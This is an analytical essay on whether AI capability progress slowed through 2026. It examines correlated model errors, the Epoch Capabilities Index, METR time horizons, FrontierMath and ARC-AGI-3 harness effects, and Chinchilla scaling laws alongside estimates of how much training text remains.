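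The pattern also appears in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each scored between 91 and 93 per cent, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the study's formula, three such models provide about as much evidence as 1.4 models with independent errors. Across six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between models in Google's Gemini family (0.40).

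### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, and every strong model is marked wrong in those cases for choosing the better response. If each model also makes unrelated mistakes on another 4 per cent of the items, it will score 92 per cent, and the correlation between any two models' errors will be about 0.48. A small number of bad labels could therefore produce most of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured. They found that label errors had a small effect when they tested ten much less accurate judges, but bad labels matter more when models make few mistakes of their own.

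Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in the more reliable datasets, 13 models agreed with a human annotator about 89 per cent of the time on texts where two other people agreed with each other. Where those two people disagreed, the figure was 66 per cent. The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts, so disagreement between models doesn't always mean they differ in ability.

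Bad labels are only part of the explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. When two models answered the same question, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent. Other possible causes include similar training text and features of the questions.

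Models also share mistakes in programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs, although programs written by the same model share even more failures.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone determines whether their forecasts are too high or too low.

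Models also give similar answers when there is no right one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to 100 open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent between different models. It suggests shared data or training on synthetic text as possible causes. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 70 to 72 per cent even when their ideas differed.

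Some real similarity remained after this correction. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the responses mentioned a river. But changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, so the architecture can't be what prevents variety here.

In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching from a transformer to Mamba, a state-space design, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. If models with different architectures make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely to be something else they share, such as training data. The trend towards similar mistakes was also stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training contributes.

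Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to bring models closer together. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and the models had only a few billion parameters, so this result can't rule out an effect from the much heavier training that frontier models receive.

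The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. This doesn't rule out an architectural cause, even though the small models are transformers too, because a model that can't tell which of two responses is better will still guess right half the time. Guessing would keep the correlation low even if some items were too hard for every transformer.

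### The pattern an architectural limit would leave

An architectural limit would cause every company's models to fail the same test items, generation after generation. Correlated errors are much weaker evidence of such a limit, because two models can fail mostly the same items while a third gets those items right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several of its 15 models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, so most of the questions it failed were answered correctly by another model.

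Some frontier models don't tend to fail on the same tasks. Across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the average error correlation was 0.90 within one group of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A limit that applied to all of them would have to show up among the few failures that Claude and Gemini share.

Researchers could look for such a limit among the questions that every model gets wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 MMLU-Pro questions, about 1.3 per cent of the test, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Researchers could check the official answers, drop any faulty questions, and give the rest to each new generation of models. Any question that a later transformer reliably answers correctly was not beyond the architecture. In a partial test of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, the models of 2026 solved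 most of the long tasks that had defeated GPT-5, although memorised fixes may have helped them.

If every generation of models fails a question, the cause may be a fact missing from all the companies' training data rather than the architecture. Researchers could test this by supplying the fact in the prompt. If the models still failed, researchers could train a transformer and a different architecture on the same data with the same amount of computation. If only the other design learned to answer, the transformer would be the likely cause.

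## Has progress slowed since reinforcement learning was added?

If progress had slowed, newer models would gain fewer points per year on tests that still leave room for improvement. Flat scores on a saturated test are not evidence of a slowdown. Comparing scores from different versions of a test, or from different harnesses, can also mislead. Few benchmarks stay useful for long. SWE-bench Verified had a supposed ceiling at 75 per cent, but models saturated it within a year. Two organisations have built broader measures that can track models over several generations.

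### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

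score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score about 12 per cent, a model at 150 would score 50 per cent, and a model at 170 would score 98 per cent. Software searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because other models were run on both benchmarks. The 2025 version linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

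A single number can't show that a model has improved at mathematics but not at writing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rose by 6.

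These figures compare the years before reasoning models with the years since. Splitting the later period in two shows whether progress slowed within it. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months after that. Scores rose by about 15 points a year in both halves.

No model set a new record between mid-June and the end of August 2026, and by then the trend line was 2.5 points above the best score. A longer gap would have started to look like a slowdown. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Epoch AI's page on the model gives it 167 points, slightly above the trend. Zvi reports in his newsletter *AI #195* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November.

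Reinforcement learning is probably not the only reason progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Among models Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the top score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by another 10 points with the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The small early gain fits Marcus's finding in April 2024 that models had improved little since GPT-4. The larger gain that followed suggests that something besides long chains of thought was also making models better.

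Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each one predicted the scores of models from the next six months. On the ECI and two other measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast. Several of the other curves could only bend upwards, but the pair of lines could just as easily have shown reasoning models improving more slowly.

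### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them. According to a review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the people doing the tasks earned extra for speed or success and had up to eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, then gave models the same tasks with no time limit.

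For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success at a task to the time the task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may take much more or less time.

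In the original study, horizons doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of this faster pace comes from retesting the same models on the revised tasks, which lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent.

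In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations again in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, cutting its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This matters when quoting a single estimate but hardly changes the trend. If the estimate for the newest model in the January table fell by the full 20 per cent and those for early 2024 models stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

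A bigger problem is that METR has too few long tasks. It first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected what the model could do, but it had too few long tasks to rule it out, according to a statement quoted in the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. A commenter there noted that Opus 4.5 had completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. METR's curve assumes that longer tasks are harder, so this pattern probably means that a few unusual tasks strongly affect the estimate.

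METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Measured horizons grew rapidly up to that point, but they can't show whether growth has slowed since.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a second edition of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

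Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in early 2026, before the correction, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On the second edition, GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, both in Epoch AI's standard harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in OpenAI's results, which the software company Vellum reproduces.

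The correction can't explain most of the jump from 10 to 75 per cent. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, a model that scored 10 per cent on the whole set would have solved only about 17 per cent of the other problems. Vellum also points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That is a reason for caution about Astra's score, but Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88 per cent without the same access.

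ARC-AGI-2 tests a different ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 the winning entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026 the winner scored 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

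These systems differed from ordinary commercial language models. The winner's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Another entry, a model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores shows that methods available in 2026 could solve the puzzles, but it isn't a clean measure of progress in large language models.

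ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, gives a better view of the leading commercial models. It puts them in small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. Models have to explore, work out what matters and plan ahead. People can solve every game. In ARC Prize's launch tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July.

In September ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, but the harnesses were different. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores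 and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

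The two headline scores also come from different effort levels. At high effort, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points. More reasoning made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The extra reasoning also made the test cheaper, because the model finished each game in fewer moves.

Astra could learn the rules of nearly all of these games when it kept its earlier reasoning. An analyst who had seen only the Standard scores might have concluded that it couldn't learn many of them, and mistaken this for a limit in the network. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cautions, however, that the higher score measures the complete system, not the model's ability alone, so the two scores are both valid but belong to different trends.

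OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9 per cent score in its opening claims and calls the test saturated. Scores with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, still had plenty of room to improve. The top Standard score has since risen from 62.7 per cent to 81.2, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and 100 per cent with an adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5. Scores also kept rising on newer programming tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2 in November, up from 56.3 for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September.

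### Signs of slower progress

In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which indicates steady progress rather than a slowdown. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such problems. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change of pace.

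Some apparent plateaus depend on which tests an index includes. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also combines many benchmarks. On an older version, noze quotes scores of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of only 0.3 points in two months. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in September, Astra led by 6 points. The newer version isn't necessarily fairer, since a company that picks new tests also decides what counts as progress. But an almost flat result on one version is weak evidence of a plateau when the same two models are well apart on its replacement.

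In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more serious case that the benchmarks overstate what models can do in real research. On his reading of OpenAI's data, the length of real research tasks that the company's models completed 80 per cent of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If that horizon had doubled every 89 days, as METR's 50 per cent horizon did, it would have reached about an hour by July.

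This is the strongest contrary evidence, because it concerns the work OpenAI most wants to automate, and the tasks had plenty of room for improvement. The success rate may have stayed flat because real research tasks depend on judgement and background knowledge that training on checkable problems doesn't supply. Six months of data from one company may also be too noisy to reveal a trend. Or OpenAI's staff may have given better models harder work, which could hide their improvement.

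The data also end before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). That rating is OpenAI's own and isn't a time horizon, so it can't settle whether progress has slowed. Adding the autumn models to the same data series would be much more useful.

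Naam expects AI to progress very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, not to plateau. His main claim is that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That claim would still hold if progress continued at its present rate for years.

### Reliability and elementary mistakes

Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate doesn't show reliability. METR's own numbers support him on this. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's original horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These two values determine the rest of the curve. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

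P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

with β at about 0.8 for GPT-5. The curve reaches 90 per cent at about 9 minutes and 99 per cent at about half a minute. The last figure is a long extrapolation, and a few failures on trivial tasks can shift it a lot. Still, someone who needed a model to be right 99 times in 100 would have got very little use from a two-hour horizon.

This objection concerns the level of performance, though, rather than how fast it is improving. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, the horizon at 80 or 99 per cent doubles as often as the one at 50 per cent, but the shape may change. From OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, the 50 per cent horizon grew by about half, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by only a quarter, from 20 minutes to 25. Over a longer period the gap is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the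 doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, which is longer than 89 days but much shorter than the seven months in METR's original study.

Critics also point to mistakes that few people would make, such as misreading the hands of a clock. A model that can solve research-level mathematics but misreads a clock doesn't have human-like general ability, and an average over many benchmarks can hide this. But a single result can't show a trend, so to show a slowdown, critics would need to give the same clock test to several generations of models and find that error rates had stopped falling.

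Learning from experience is another reported weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that tests whether models improve with repeated attempts at a complex board game, and the first results suggested that they struggle to. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires models to learn an unfamiliar game as they play, rose sharply in the following months, but the two tests differ too much for those gains to refute Epoch's results. Models may learn the rules of a small game quickly and still improve little at a complicated one.

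Users may notice less improvement than the benchmarks show. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. In *AI #197*, he finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. These are one person's impressions, but they fit a pattern in which older models already handle everyday requests nearly as well as possible, and newer models are better mainly at work that few people give them.

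### What the trends combine

A rising score can have many causes. Around the time progress sped up, developers were using more reinforcement learning, but they were also training models to write out their reasoning and using more computation for each answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within the same few months, so it can't separate their effects using its trend lines. Budgets and data changed too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software cuts the training computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. Their estimate covers everything that makes training more efficient, including any improvements in architecture, data and training methods.

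The ECI measures progress per year, and progress per dollar may look quite different. Naam argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. If he is right, the steady gain of 14 points a year resembles that of the invented model A in the first section, which gained ten points with every tenfold increase in cost. Such progress would slow once developers could no longer keep multiplying their budgets.

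The April 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, and the August version scored 155.2. The two versions may differ only in their training. If so, training alone added about 6 points in under four months, which is more than the frontier typically gains in that time. However, DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders and could copy methods that already worked.

Another approach is to remove the chain of thought, so that the model must answer without writing out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 benchmarks under this condition, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. Longer reasoning therefore can't fully explain Astra's improvement. The gain could come from a larger network, better pre-training, reinforcement learning that also improved quick answers, or an architectural change that OpenAI has not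 disclosed.

Even with the causes separated, a straight line can't show how far it will continue. A curve that levels off at 200 points on the ECI and one that never levels off could look almost identical between 137 and 167. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments that keep the network fixed and increase one ingredient at a time.

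## Has training on text run out of room?

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind on pre-training, keeping the basic design of the network fixed while varying its size and the amount of text. Much of the later talk about a "wall" refers to the curve they fitted, whether or not the speakers know it.

### The scaling law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the results:

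L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token described in the first section. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and α determine how much the model's finite size adds to the loss, and B and β determine how much the finite amount of training text adds. E is the loss that would remain if N and D grew without limit. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

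The DeepMind team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the size term falls to 0.0382 and the data term to 0.0856, so the loss is 1.814. This halves the distance to E, from 0.247 to 0.124. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger run needs about 100 times as much computation, and halving the distance again would take another factor of 100. If the first run cost $10 million, the second would cost $1 billion and the third $100 billion at the same prices.

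The formula also explains why some earlier models did badly for their size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, which gives a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25. Previous research had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on size. Chinchilla used the same computation as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. If the giant models of 2021 seemed to benefit little from their size, the cause was a poor balance of parameters and text rather than a limit of the transformer.

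Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The other was that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, because the researchers had averaged the errors where they should have summed them. The new fit was

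L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The newer fit supports Chinchilla's practical advice better than the original fit did. It puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the original fit implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the Chinchilla result as reproduced and robust to sizable perturbations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative computation | Loss, original fit | Loss, 2024 fit |
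|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 1.848 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The two fits' estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, slightly more than the drop in loss that the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Both fits rest on models with no more than about 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. The claim that loss keeps falling regularly is much better supported than any particular estimate of the floor.

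### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the part that nobody could predict. After "The winning raffle ticket was number", even a perfect model can only spread its probability across the possible numbers. A model with a loss of 1.69 gives the actual next token a probability of about 18 per cent (geometric mean), compared with about 14 per cent for Chinchilla.

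Most of what people value in a language model lies in the last few per cent of the possible reduction in loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a starting loss of 10.37 for these models, which is what a model would score if it gave all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 97 per cent of the way from there to the floor. But it got almost a third of the MMLU questions wrong, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on the same exam a year later.

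This is because L is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on a difficult skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving those answers a probability of 10 per cent to giving them 99 per cent has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and ability, since it doesn't reward a model for predicting what a typical writer would have put next. A model could get better at proving theorems even if its prediction error could fall no further.

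E alone cannot rule out an architectural limit, because it is simply the part of the loss that does not shrink as N and D grow. If transformers had a weakness that neither size nor data could fix, E would include it along with the unpredictability of the text, and nobody could separate the two from this curve alone. Training a second design on the same text would help to separate them. The text's entropy is the same for every design, so a lower floor for the second design would be evidence of a weakness in the transformer.

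### How the talk of a wall began

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed OpenAI employees as saying that the company's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The journalist Heath (2024) had also reported that Google and others were seeing diminishing returns. On 22 November he wrote that the main theme at a gathering of about 350 executives, engineers and investors in San Francisco was that progress was hitting a wall. The people there thought this might not matter, because attention was moving to reasoning models and agents.

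The best-known statement on the record came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that May. He told Reuters in November that the gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference in December he said that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because computing power kept growing while there was only one internet. He was well placed to know, but he was then running a rival company with a different research plan, and he published no measurements with the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already responded to the November reports by posting that there was no wall.

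Some of the Orion story was later confirmed. Altman said in February 2025 that Orion would become GPT-4.5 and would be the company's last model without a built-in chain of thought. OpenAI released it on 27 February as a research preview and called it its largest model so far. In April the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because of cost, and it did so in July, less than five months after the launch. GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks and cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5.

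OpenAI did not confirm that GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the company's expectations, and it has never published the model's parameter count, the amount of text it was trained on, or its loss. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the model's loss matched the scaling curve. A model that matched it could easily have disappointed OpenAI, since on that curve spending a great deal of money reduces loss only modestly.

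The results that outsiders can check suggest progress at a high cost. GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on Epoch AI's capabilities index, though better data and later training may account for part of this gain. The first reasoning models were already reaching high scores with smaller networks, and OpenAI had little reason to keep selling a model as expensive to run as GPT-4.5.

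### How much text is left

Sutskever's argument was about the supply of training text. Most dates in this debate come from the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which estimates the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and accounts for training on the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on datasets as large as the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

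The range begins this year, but the largest disclosed training sets are well below the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about a ninth of that. Under Hoffmann's rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so training on nine times the text would take about 80 times the computation. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the computation used for pre-training runs grew at that rate and developers followed the rule, their datasets would grow 1.8-fold a year, reaching 100 trillion tokens in about two years and 300 trillion in about four.

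However, developers don't follow the rule closely, because it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. A company with millions of users saves money by training a smaller model on far more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training this way uses up text sooner. The ratio is also hard to define for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. V4-Pro had about 20 training tokens for each of its parameters, but nearly 700 for each parameter it uses on a given token.

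The published figures also suggest that the amount of text used for training may be growing more slowly. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in April 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro a year later. Good text may be scarcer than the estimate suggests, or developers may have found that selecting text carefully improves models more than adding more of it. The strongest closed models may use far more text, but their developers don't disclose the amount.

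The simplest way for developers to stretch the supply of text is to train on it more than once. Hoffmann's formula can't be used to estimate the benefit of this, because the models behind it were trained on each piece of text only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore treats the size of the dataset and the number of tokens processed in training as separate quantities. In one of the sets of experiments it reanalyses, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text help almost as much as the same amount of new text. Further passes help less and less, and eventually not at all. The 300 trillion estimate already includes repetition, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice.

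Models can generate synthetic text with no obvious upper limit, but its record in pre-training is mixed. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of human text. Mixing the two can speed up training by a factor of five to ten, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task. Earlier work found that performance can collapse when synthetic text replaces real text from one generation of models to the next, though keeping some real text in the mixture avoids this. Synthetic data has done much better in the later stages of training, as one would expect where a program can check the answers and developers can discard the wrong ones, a check that isn't available for something like a synthetic essay on medieval trade.

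Video and images are another source of training data. In unofficial notes from a question session with Jeff Dean and other members of Google's Gemini team, posted by the blogger gdymind, one speaker doubts that data is running out because Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video. The same notes describe pre-training as a zero-sum game between types of data. With a fixed training budget, using more video means using less text, and it is unclear how much video teaches a model about subjects such as contract law.

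Better filtering may matter more than any of these. The Gemini team reportedly spends a lot of time on it, partly to remove text that weaker models have put on the web. According to a count by the company Graphite that Stanford HAI cites, about half of newly published online content was machine-generated by early 2025, so the web is growing faster than the supply of human writing on it. Stanford HAI's main example of what curation can do is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It says the model is comparable on some tests to xAI's Grok 4, which it lists at 3 trillion. The example is weaker than it sounds, because in the accompanying chart of mathematics competition results, an Olmo 3 model scores 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scores 92.7. Reinforcement learning also raises scores on competition mathematics so much that it is hard to infer much from them about the text a model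 started from.

### What the companies report from Gemini 3 onward

Google made the clearest public claim that pre-training still works. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, credited the model's gains to improvements in pre-training and later training. He wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He was promoting a product, however. Also, "improving pre-training" could mean a larger network, more text, better text or a better training method.

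Google has not published a figure that would settle which it was, and outsiders disagree. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, concluded that Gemini 3 was a much larger model, because it scored very well on a measure of accuracy that tends to rise with size among open-weight models. The investor Tunguz wrote that it had one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. If Kellogg is right, the old method of scaling still worked, whereas if Tunguz is right, Google got its gain without a larger network.

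OpenAI released its first fully retrained base model after GPT-4.5 in April 2026, 14 months later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. If that is accurate, GPT-5 and its immediate successors got most of their improvement from sources other than a new base model, and the rising scores of 2025 are little evidence for or against further gains from pre-training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The company told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not say how much of that run was pre-training, and reinforcement learning now takes a substantial share of some developers'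 budgets.

The best clue that Anthropic has built a bigger base model is the price of Claude Mythos. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times its prices for Claude Opus 4.7. A much larger network could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of chips or customers' willingness to pay more.

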